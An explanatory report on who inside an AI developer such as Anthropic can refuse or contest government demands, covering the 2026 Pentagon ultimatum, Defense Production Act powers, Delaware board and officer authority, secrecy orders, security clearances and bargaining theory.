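# Who inside a frontier AI developer can refuse a government demand

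## What a government demand is and what it means to refuse one

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Governments want to use these models, have them changed, limit who else may use them, and learn what they can do. A government demand is any request, contract term, order or threat that officials use to try to make a developer do or stop doing something with its AI systems. Refusal authority is the power to decide, on the company's behalf, to refuse or contest such a demand.

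On Tuesday 24 February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday evening to let the military use the company's Claude model without restriction. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that Hegseth brought the deputy secretary, two under secretaries, the research and acquisition chiefs, a spokesman and the Pentagon's top lawyer. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the department would either cut ties and declare the company a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt its model. A supply-chain risk declaration is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it shuts the supplier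 out of defence work. Whether Amodei could answer the demand alone depended on corporate law and on Anthropic's own governing documents.

### Three kinds of demand

The mildest kind of demand is a proposed contract term. The Defense Department is a customer, and a supplier may turn a customer down. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that in January 2026 Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts adopt "any lawful use" language within 180 days, which conflicted with Anthropic's two limits. Anthropic could decline that language, and the department could then take its business elsewhere. *Pentagon to Anthropic* (Reason, 2026) fiercely attacked the ultimatum, but even it treated a cancelled contract as disappointing but within bounds. The loss would have been bearable, as the contract was worth $200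 million and the company was valued at $380 billion, according to *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises* (Kahn, 2026).

A company has less freedom to refuse a binding order. It must obey the order or challenge it in court, and it can do both at once. A subpoena compels documents or testimony. A surveillance directive compels help with intelligence collection, often under a nondisclosure order that bars the recipient from telling others about it. An export-control letter restricts who may receive a technology, and a priority order under the Defense Production Act puts the government's work ahead of other customers'. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company switched both off for every customer, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) described in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends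 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A bipartisan bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it judged capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

A government can also threaten a company without a legal order. At the February meeting, Hegseth was describing what the department might do; no order yet existed for Anthropic to obey or for a judge to review. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. The two threatened penalties rested on opposite premises, that Claude was too risky for defence contractors to use and that the military could not do without it. Kahn reported that Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the position "incoherent".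 An incoherent threat can still work, because the recipient has to guess what officials will do as well as what a judge would allow.

The type of demand can also change during a dispute. By the Friday of that week, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act and turned to the supply-chain designation, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Voluntary arrangements can also become mandatory in practice. A 2026 executive order on AI security relies on developers volunteering their models for government testing before release, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*. Yet by October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's AI framework as, in effect, a licensing system. The framework was still unpublished, which makes it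 hard for a developer to tell whether it may decline.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Act in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. It originally included a title that let the government requisition property, but that title lapsed in 1953, according to Congressional Research Service testimony (2024). Three titles remain. Title I contains the powers to compel, known as priorities and allocations. Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers, including a power to gather information that the Biden administration used to make AI developers report on training and safety tests. Hegseth was most likely threatening to use Title I, which Rozenshtein considers an enormous escalation.

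Title I gives the president two powers, both set out in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. The president may require companies to perform defence contracts ahead of all others and, to secure that priority, may require any person capable of performing those contracts to accept them. The president may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence.

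*Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, normally requires a company to accept a rated order, meaning one that carries a government priority rating. The company may not charge more for it or impose different terms than on comparable orders. It has 15 working days to reply in writing, or 10 if the order carries the higher of the two ratings, though in some emergencies the government may cut that to six hours. The company may reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, provided that it treats its customers alike. The Commerce Department can remove both exceptions, because they apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce".

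For AI, the uncontroversial use is to give the government the same model as everyone else, but sooner. The dispute begins when officials want something different from what other customers get. Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands of this kind.

One demand is for Claude without the contractual limits. The government can argue that this is the same product, with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), on different terms, and that the allocation power expressly covers conditions. Anthropic can reply that its usage rules are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude without them to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument was certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly stronger case because the allocation language is so broad.

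The other demand is that Anthropic retrain the model to remove restraints built into it. That looks much more like a new product, and it is unsettled whether the Act can compel a company to make something it does not ordinarily make. Some federal agencies have said it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress should have stated such a power clearly and did not. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, where Baker sets out this reading, still holds that the Act's application to AI "can be substantial". The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which judges distrust claims of vast power drawn from vague statutes, also counts against the government. But the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, and government lawyers could describe retraining in those words. Retraining also raises a free-speech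 question because, if choices about training are editorial choices, forcing them may compel the company to express values it rejects. Several Supreme Court justices, though, have doubted how far the protection for editorial choices reaches.

An expert cited in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* said that no administration had used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Refusing such an order carries criminal penalties, so a company that received one would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days.

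The Act may soon change. Its main powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved that date to 11 December as part of a stopgap package. The president signed the package on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse. A House bill to renew the Act for five years left committee on a 41–0 vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit may be weaker than it looks, since the president declares national emergencies and natural disasters.

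### Whether the company may refuse, and who decides

All of this concerns what the company may lawfully do. Who inside it decides is a separate question. A company may have the right to decline a contract term but accept it because the one person with authority wants the deal. Or it may have a duty to obey an order that a single officer is quietly holding up. The priority-order rules, for example, place the duty on the "person" who receives the order, which in practice means the company, and set a deadline for the reply, but they leave the company to decide who approves it.

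Lawfulness also doesn't settle whether a demand deserves obedience. "Any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and Rozenshtein stresses that Congress has set no substantive rules for military AI. Some uses would therefore be lawful only because no legislature had considered them. A demand can also be lawful but illegitimate, for instance if officials use a valid power to punish a critic. Refusals raise the same question of legitimacy. Kahn quotes Rozenshtein as saying he would not want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions, and as objecting to "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO", neither of whom had a mandate from Congress.

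### The powers that make up refusal authority

Refusal authority is really a bundle of powers, and a company can give them to different people.

| Power | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Decide | Give the company's answer |
| Veto | Withhold a consent that the company needs before it may comply |
| Delay | Hold up compliance for a review or a vote, without having the last word |
| Litigate | Take the government to court, or choose not to |
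| Disclose | Tell directors, staff, Congress or the public that the demand exists |
| Resign | Leave, and take away a signature, a skill or some of the company's credibility |
| Replace the decider | Remove the person who gave the answer, or who is about to |

A veto holder is a person or body with the second of these powers. This power can stop the company from giving in but cannot make it obey an order that it ought to obey. A trust that can elect new directors over several months has real power over a company's general course but very little over an answer due within days. A nondisclosure order may take away the power to disclose, and so keep everyone else from using their own powers. A resignation does not hinder the government if the successor is more compliant, although it can hurt a company that depends on scarce researchers. Kahn noted speculation that some Anthropic staff would leave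 if the company gave way.

The chief executive runs the company, usually speaks for it, and takes calls from officials. The general counsel, its chief lawyer, advises on whether a demand binds the company and manages any lawsuit. The board of directors oversees the chief executive and can dismiss them. Control above the board varies by company. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of its directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's for-profit company. At other developers, a founder or a parent company has control. Safety leadership means the executives, officers and committees responsible for judging whether a model, or a use of it, is safe. They often know the most about what a demand would do, but their formal power varies widely.

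### Capture and coercion

Two things can go wrong with whoever holds these powers. One is capture, in which the company's own leaders use the power to refuse or comply for their private ends. For example, a chief executive might defy a lawful subpoena for safety-test records and claim to be protecting users, when the records would show that the chief executive overruled a warning. This differs from the "regulatory capture" of which David Sacks, the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic. He meant that the company was promoting rules that few rivals could meet.

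Agreeing to a government demand can also be a form of capture. A chief executive might remove a safety restriction at officials' request in return for the end of an investigation into his or her own share dealings, or for a subsidised loan to another business he or she owns. Outsiders would see a cooperative company. These examples are hypothetical, but officials do have favours to give. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Defense Department's budget request for 2027 included about $30.4 billion for activities under the Defense Production Act, and Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries. Taking a contract because it is profitable is not capture, since weighing such benefits is part of a board's job, but the distinction is less clear when the person deciding owns a large part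 of the company.

Officials coerce a company when they secure compliance by threatening it or the people who decide for it. The February ultimatum was an attempt at coercion. Losing a $200 million contract is a commercial setback, but the supply-chain label threatened Anthropic's sales to every company that also worked for the Pentagon. Ball told reporters that the label would amount to the government trying to put a firm out of business over a political disagreement. Officials can also threaten individuals, for example with prosecution, and a chief executive facing such a threat may give up something the company would have fought for.

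Every law coerces in a loose sense, since a subpoena also has a penalty behind it. The February threat was different because much of the damage could come before any judge had ruled, as customers left and investors grew alarmed. An official can also offer a favour and make a threat in the same conversation. Directors who learn only that the chief executive has agreed cannot tell whether the favour or the threat led to the agreement.

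## What the law gives executives, lawyers and directors, and whom secrecy shuts out

Corporate law normally lets a company's directors make the final decision on how to answer a government demand and replace the executive who speaks for the company. They can use these powers only if they learn of the demand in time, and secrecy rules sometimes forbid anyone from telling them.

### How the decision reaches the chief executive

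Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines who may act for them. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board manages the corporation or has others manage it "under the direction of" the board. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) explains that shareholders do not manage the corporation, even though their money is at risk. A large investor who wants a developer to do business with the Pentagon therefore cannot order it to accept the Pentagon's terms. The investor can only lobby the directors, vote against them or sue.

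Most boards meet a few times a year and leave daily management to executives. Delaware law lets the bylaws or a board resolution set each officer's duties, and the chief executive usually gets broad authority over ordinary business. Outsiders may generally rely on the authority a chief executive appears to have. In practice, the chief executive decides how the company responds to a government demand unless the board has reserved that decision for itself or steps in.

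Anthropic's talks with the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) show how much this leaves to one person. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Amodei trading emails and draft contract language for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei attended the February meeting with Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, and announced Anthropic's refusal two days later. Anthropic had also agreed during the talks to drop most of its usage restrictions, keeping only those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Each concession was also a response to a government demand, and a board that reviews only the final refusal leaves those earlier decisions to management.

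A chief executive should take extraordinary matters to the board, but no statute lists which matters are extraordinary. Losing the Pentagon contract was a small matter for Anthropic, but risking the supply-chain label was a very large one. An executive who faces both in the same conversation would be wise to get the board's approval before answering.

A company can also move the decision away from the board. Section 141(a) lets a company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) give some of the board's powers to other people. Since 2024, section 122(18) has let a corporation promise its shareholders by contract that it will not take a specified step without their consent or that of someone else they name. A developer could use either provision to give someone a veto over complying with government demands. Without such an arrangement, a trust or parent company that only elects directors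 has to act through them.

### When the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive

The board can overrule a chief executive because it disagrees, without finding misconduct. On a seven-member board, four directors make a quorum and three of those four can decide, unless the charter or bylaws set different numbers. Directors can meet by telephone. They can also act in writing without a meeting, but only if all of them consent, so one dissenter can force a meeting but cannot block the result alone. Bylaws usually require notice of a special meeting, but directors can waive it. A board that knew about Hegseth's three-day deadline could have met before it passed.

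The board can also dismiss the chief executive. Delaware law lets the bylaws or the board set officers' terms, and boards normally keep the right to dismiss without giving a reason, although they may owe severance pay. A dismissed chief executive who is also a director keeps the board seat, because shareholders, not other directors, have the power to remove directors. If the charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause. This rule can protect directors chosen by a body such as Anthropic's trust from removal by other shareholders.

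Timing limits both powers. The company may have to honour a contract the chief executive has already signed, and a board resolution can't recover model weights that engineers have already delivered. A public refusal is easier to reverse, but officials may have punished the company for it by then.

A board can set up a committee in advance to handle urgent demands. Delaware law allows a committee of one or more directors to use nearly all of the board's powers, but not to change the bylaws or handle certain matters that need a shareholder vote. Only directors can be members, so a head of safety or an outside trustee could advise the committee but not vote.

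### What directors may lawfully decide

Directors owe the company a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, describes judges as deferring to directors who meet both duties. Under this deference, known as the business judgment rule, judges presume that the decision was proper and do not replace it with their own, even if it turned out badly. The rule protects a board that gives in to a government demand to keep a contract as much as one that refuses and loses it.

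Directors of public benefit corporations have more explicit room to weigh interests other than shareholders' returns. Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law defines this type of company, and section 365 requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, states the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Section 365(b) treats a balancing decision as proper if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

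A board would probably pass this test whether it concluded that humanity benefits if its model stays out of autonomous weapons, or concluded that humanity benefits if democratic armies have the best models and dropped the restriction. John Morley, a Yale law professor, and Berger and Simmerman, two lawyers who helped him design Anthropic's trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form "allows" the board to pursue all three interests at once. The form makes refusal easier to defend but does not require it. Section 365(b) also gives the people affected no right to sue over how the board balances those interests, so an American who feared surveillance by Claude could not use these provisions to hold Anthropic's directors to their restriction.

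Directors may not knowingly cause the company to break the law, even if doing so would be profitable. In a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy, the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." A director who intends a violation acts in bad faith, so the business judgment rule does not protect that director, and the company's charter cannot exempt them from paying damages.

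A board therefore cannot ignore a valid Defense Production Act order just because the fine costs less than complying. It can lawfully ask a court to block the order. It can also act on counsel's honest advice that the order is invalid, though the company will bear the penalty if the advice is wrong. If a judge upholds the order and no court suspends it, the board has to obey, regardless of the company's stated public benefit.

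The same limit sometimes requires a refusal. The Stored Communications Act bars the communications providers it covers from giving customers' messages to officials who lack legal process, with exceptions such as emergencies. If an official phones a covered provider's chief executive to ask informally for a user's messages, neither the chief executive nor the board may agree as a favour.

### A refusal that costs the company a contract

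Suppose the directors of a public benefit corporation, after hearing from the chief executive and the general counsel, approve a refusal to remove a safety restriction. The company loses a $200 million government contract. Officials then label it a security risk, and other customers leave. Several kinds of shareholder might sue.

| Who might sue | What they would argue | What the directors would answer |
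|---|---|---|
| A shareholder suing on the company's behalf | The directors put their own politics ahead of the company | They had no personal stake, took advice, and judged that the use would harm the company more than losing the contract |
| A shareholder seeking internal records | The losses suggest mismanagement | A costly decision is not evidence of wrongdoing |
| Holders of at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | The board gave profit too little weight against the public benefit | The balance was informed, disinterested and within reason |
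| Investors who bought shares before the losses | The company misled them about the risk of retaliation | The company had disclosed that risk |

Before a judge considers the refusal, a shareholder suing on the company's behalf must ask the board to sue, or show that too few directors could consider that request impartially. Any damages go to the company. Most charters release directors from damages for carelessness, so the shareholder would have to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

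The closest precedent is Will's 2023 Delaware Court of Chancery opinion in *Simeone v. Walt Disney Company*. In March 2022 Disney publicly opposed a Florida bill restricting classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. Florida's legislature then voted to dissolve the special district through which Disney governed the land around its resort. Disney's share price fell from $145.70 in early March to $91.84 in mid-July. A shareholder demanded the company's records, arguing that the directors had either followed their own beliefs or ignored a known risk.

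Vice Chancellor Lori Will turned him down because he had not shown a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law. The board had held a special meeting, questioned management and taken account of angry employees, whose goodwill mattered to the business. Some directors' links to a campaigning charity did not give them a conflict of interest. Will also said that the board may delegate carrying out a policy to management but "alone bears the ultimate responsibility" for setting it.

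An AI developer's directors could take a good deal of comfort from this, with some reservations. The case concerned a request for records, and Will rejected it on two other grounds, one being that the stated purposes were really those of the shareholder's lawyers. The developer would have turned down a customer, whereas Disney had spoken out on a law. Will also left open whether defying a political threat could ever suggest wrongdoing, because the record contained no warning of financial consequences before Disney first took its stand. Anthropic did have such a warning, since Hegseth told Amodei what the department would do.

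Even so, a shareholder would probably lose. Directors can weigh a threat like any other risk, and can consider the chance that a court will find it unlawful. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation, though it accepted that the department was free to buy its AI elsewhere. A Delaware judge would look at what the directors knew when they decided, so the later ruling would help them mainly as evidence that their view of the threat was reasonable.

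Atkins (2026), in *AI Guardrails and Corporate Governance*, makes the shareholders' case. She asks whether a board that limits lawful uses is letting an executive's politics shrink the company's market, and warns that other customers will wonder what the company might refuse next. Her example is a base under drone attack with 90 seconds' warning, where a guardrail might stop the software. This is a serious commercial objection that directors ought to discuss, but it is weaker as a legal one. Atkins accepts that Anthropic may set its own values within the law, and she does not discuss its duties as a public benefit corporation. The directors could also answer on commercial grounds, because Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and whether a product is fit for a use is an ordinary business judgement.

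Shareholders who lose in court can usually still vote the directors out. That remedy is weaker at Anthropic, whose prospectus warns that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

The directors' defence depends on their having no personal stake. A chief executive has one if she drops a restriction in return for a personal favour or because officials have threatened to prosecute her. In either case she should tell the board and let other directors decide. Section 144 of the Delaware Code sets out a procedure for informed, disinterested directors to approve the company's deals with an executive or with another business in which the executive has an interest. The procedure is poorly suited to a private favour from an official, because on paper the company is dealing only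 with the government.

It would also be hard to discover. Will refused to give the Disney shareholder any emails because the board's minutes and policies were enough, and courts usually take that approach in such cases. A deal that a chief executive makes with an official by phone will not appear in board minutes unless the chief executive reports it.

### The general counsel

The general counsel is also likely to see the terms of a demand early. Their client is the company, although the chief executive may have hired them and may be able to dismiss them. Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, sets out the duties of a lawyer whose client is an organization.

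The duty to report upward applies only if the lawyer knows that someone in the company is breaking a legal duty owed to it, or is breaking the law in a way that others could attribute to it. Substantial injury to the company must also be likely. The lawyer must then do what is reasonably necessary in the company's best interest, which normally means taking the matter to a higher authority and, if it is serious enough, to the board.

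The rule deals better with capture than with coercion when the government makes a demand. If the chief executive plans to give officials users' messages without the legal process that the law requires, the general counsel should go to the board. The general counsel should also do so if the chief executive is trading away a safety restriction for a personal favour, since that breaches the duty of loyalty. But a chief executive frightened into accepting "any lawful use" may have broken no law and no duty. Under the official comment to the rule, lawyers must ordinarily accept such decisions "even if their utility or prudence is doubtful". The general counsel may still tell the board, and a sensible one would, but the rule does not require it.

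In practice, counsel can block more than this suggests. They can ask officials to put an oral demand in writing and cite the law behind it, which ends some demands and narrows others. They can refuse to approve a contract or sign a filing. Their written advice also changes the legal position of everyone who reads it. An executive who breaks the law after counsel's warning has done so knowingly rather than by mistake, and loses most of the protection that directors and officers have, which is a risk few executives will take.

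The general counsel's influence is greatest when compliance would be illegal and weakens as the law more clearly favours the government. It can also work against refusal, since counsel who conclude that an order is binding will advise the company to obey. The company, as the client, makes the final decision, and a chief executive who dislikes the advice can ask an outside firm for a second opinion or, if the bylaws allow, dismiss the general counsel. Under Rule 1.13(e), a lawyer who believes that reporting upward led to the dismissal must make sure the board learns of it, so the dismissal may alert directors whom the chief executive hoped to keep out of the matter.

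If the board itself insists on a clear violation of law, the Model Rule lets the lawyer disclose confidential information outside the company, but only as far as necessary to prevent substantial injury to the company. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, did not adopt that exception. A lawyer under California's version may resign but may not cite the rule as permission to go to the press or Congress.

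### Who may learn of a secret demand

A national security letter can prevent the people with authority from talking to one another, which everything so far has assumed they can do. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* describes it as a written command, usually from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), that works much like an administrative subpoena for customer records. A letter to a communications provider can seek a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but it cannot order the company to retrain a model or hand over its weights.

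If the FBI certifies that disclosure could endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety, the company that receives the letter must keep it secret. The U.S. Code's *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lets the company tell the people it needs to comply, a lawyer who can advise on the request, and anyone else the FBI director permits. Each of them must also keep it secret. Anyone who breaks this duty intending to obstruct the investigation can face up to five years in prison.

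That list does not include directors or the chief executive. If a letter reaches the team that handles legal requests, the team may tell the engineer who retrieves the records and the general counsel, who gives legal advice. If company policy required the board to approve every such release, counsel could argue that the company could not comply without telling the directors. But the exception covers people needed to comply, so it is a poor fit for a director who wants to consider refusing. The cautious course is to ask the FBI for permission to tell the directors, which lets the agency that made the demand decide whether they can discuss resisting it.

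The few people who know about a letter can still challenge the gag. In *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (Newman, 2008), an internet company contested both the gag and the limits on judges' power to review it. The federal appeals court held that the government must go to a judge to justify the gag if the recipient objects. Congress later added a similar procedure to the statute, which gives the government 30 days to apply. Recipients may also publish roughly how many letters they have had to comply with. Directors can therefore learn that the company received letters in a given half-year, but not whom the letters concerned or whether anyone considered contesting them.

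The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, by contrast, has no list of colleagues whom the recipient of a directive may tell. A directive requires the provider to assist in a way that protects the secrecy of the surveillance, and to keep any records under security procedures that the government has approved. Directives are generally classified, so only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read them. A lawyer and a few engineers can end up deciding whether to challenge or refuse one. The provider can ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to change or cancel a directive. It can also refuse to comply, as Yahoo did under an earlier version of the law, and leave the government to ask the court to compel it.

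### Clearances and excluded directors

Classified contracts shut out directors in another way. The industrial security rule, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, governs companies that handle classified information. It covers Anthropic because the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

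A company can get this clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. The eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* then requires three officials to obtain and keep personal clearances: the senior management official, the facility security officer and the head of the insider threat programme. One person may hold more than one of these posts. The senior management official, often the chief executive, has ultimate authority over the facility. The eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires that official to stay fully informed about the facility's classified work and forbids passing accountability for it to a subordinate.

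The company must also list everyone else who can directly or indirectly influence its management or its classified contracts, and anyone with a majority stake. The list will normally include directors. For each person on it, the government either requires a clearance or lets the company formally exclude them from classified information.

To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution and sends the government a copy. In wording supplied by the rule, the board affirms that the director will not need or have access to the classified information and does not hold a position that would let them "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices in the performance of classified contracts".

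This second statement is hard to reconcile with refusal authority. If a company needs a director's consent to loosen a restriction on a classified contract, the government could say that the director can plainly affect how the company performs the contract, and insist that the director hold a clearance. The company could reply that the director decides what it will offer to sell, before performance begins, and that keeping to agreed terms does not harm performance. The company's reading seems reasonable for limits written into the contract from the start, but less convincing for a director who wants to stop a particular task halfway through.

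The wording for temporary exclusions is less strict. While a newly appointed senior manager waits for a clearance, the board need only affirm that the person can be kept away from the information, and a cleared employee has to cover the manager's security duties. The rule does not allow temporary exclusion for the security officer or the head of the insider threat programme.

Officials can also use clearances to put pressure on individuals. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have rarely reviewed the merits of a denial since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. If a chief executive who serves as senior management official lost their clearance, the company would have to put a cleared person in that role or risk its facility clearance. The government may also invalidate the facility clearance, which stops the company from bidding for new classified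 work.

### What people can refuse when nobody may tell them

A director without a clearance can still vote on general policy. Anthropic's two restrictions were unclassified contract terms, so any director could have debated and insisted on them. But an uncleared director cannot judge whether a restriction covers a particular classified operation. Even cleared executives may be unable to, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce the terms technologically and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

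The director has to rely on summaries. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and suitable experts, even if the chief executive's account of a secret demand turns out to be wrong, but it gives them no way to check that account. A captured chief executive could use the secrecy to hide a bargain, and a coerced one might be unable to ask the rest of the board for help.

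Anthropic's trustees have less access to information than its directors. They may request information from the company, but Morley and colleagues note that the company may withhold confidential customer information, and the Defense Department is a customer. The trustees can still choose directors they trust to refuse a government demand, but they may not learn whether those directors ever had the chance to refuse one.

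A parent company may be in the same position. The government processes parent and subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent needs a clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. Otherwise the parent may be excluded. The standard exclusion wording covers organisations as well as individuals.

The government goes much further when the owner is foreign. Under the eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a foreign interest's power over a company's management counts as foreign control if using that power could expose classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. A foreign parent's veto over Pentagon work could easily meet that description.

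DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* sets out the remedies, which grow stricter with the size of the stake. A foreign owner entitled to a board seat but without effective control may keep its representative on the board, while cleared American directors and executives oversee classified matters through a government security committee. An owner with effective control may have to sign a proxy agreement, which gives its voting rights to three cleared US citizens with no earlier ties to either company. These proxy holders still need the owner's approval to sell substantial assets, pledge the shares, merge or dissolve the company, or file for bankruptcy. They decide everything else, including how to answer a government demand, so the foreign owner could not stop its subsidiary from building a weapon.

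For an American developer, the most direct legal remedy is a board committee whose members all hold clearances. It could hear classified demands and use the full board's power to reject them, and its members would not have to rely on the chief executive's account of what officials had asked. But the government making the demand also decides which directors can hold clearances.

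## What theory predicts about one decider and several

Under corporate law, a developer's board can let the chief executive decide how to answer a government demand, keep the decision for itself, or require several people to consent before the company complies. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have studied similar choices in wage talks, companies and legislatures. Their models leave out a great deal, so they predict the direction of an effect better than its size.

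### Giving up the power to concede

Officials threaten a company to make it give something up, so the threat achieves little if the person they threaten has no power to concede. The economist Thomas Schelling concluded in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. He imagined a buyer haggling over a house worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

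A company's own rules can have this effect. In another of his examples, a board authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000, and the directors cannot meet again for several months. An AI developer could likewise forbid its chief executive to drop a safety restriction without a vote of outside trustees that takes at least 60 days. If an official then threatened the chief executive with a Friday deadline, the chief executive would be unable to comply in time.

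Officials have to know about the rule before they make the threat. Once they have staked their reputation on the threat, neither side can easily back down and both may lose. The government also has reasons to hold firm. Schelling expects a party to have an advantage if it can point to many other negotiations in which a concession would hurt it, and the Pentagon bargains with several AI developers. Exempting Anthropic from the "any lawful use" terms might have led other suppliers to ask for the same.

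Companies can also commit themselves by staking their reputation. If a developer promises the public that its model will not conduct mass surveillance, it could lose customers and staff by breaking the promise, and officials know that. But this works only if the public can see whether the company keeps its promise. Under a classified contract, the company might give way without its customers finding out, so officials have less reason to believe that it will refuse.

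Officials can also approach whoever now holds the power the chief executive gave up. The house seller, for instance, could find the person who took the bet and pay them a modest sum to cancel it. Schelling says most contractual commitments only move the negotiation to someone else, in the hope that this person is harder to reach or has less reason to concede. Giving trustees a veto therefore helps only if they are harder to pressure than the chief executive.

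Vague commitments are easier to undo. If a company bans weapons that fire without human involvement but never defines human involvement, officials can argue that a looser arrangement still complies, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company gave way. Officials can also ask for a series of changes, each too small to need the trustees' vote.

### Formal authority without information

A board may have the right to make a decision without controlling it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). In their model, a principal, such as a board, has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent, such as a chief executive, proposes one. Both try to find out what each project would yield. If the principal finds out, she picks the project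 she likes best; otherwise she approves the agent's proposal, because she would expect to do worse by choosing blindly.

If the principal (here, the board) learns enough to judge a decision with probability E and the agent (the chief executive) does so with probability e, the agent effectively decides with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose, for illustration, that the directors understand 20% of government demands well enough to judge them and the chief executive understands 90%. The chief executive then effectively decides the response to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of demands, although the board has formal authority over all of them.

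Deadlines give the agent more control over the decision. In a version of the model with a time limit, the principal investigates less when the decision is more urgent and is more likely to approve the agent's proposal. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to approve them. A three-day ultimatum would put many boards in that position.

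The agent may also withhold information. He helps the principal learn more only if he expects to do better from her informed choice than from keeping control himself. If a chief executive expects to get 30% of what they want from an informed board's decision, but has a 90% chance of working out what they prefer and getting it if the board stays uninformed, they will say as little as possible. Directors therefore hear least when their interests differ most from the chief executive's. Coercion can create such a difference suddenly, while the board still trusts the chief executive because of past conduct.

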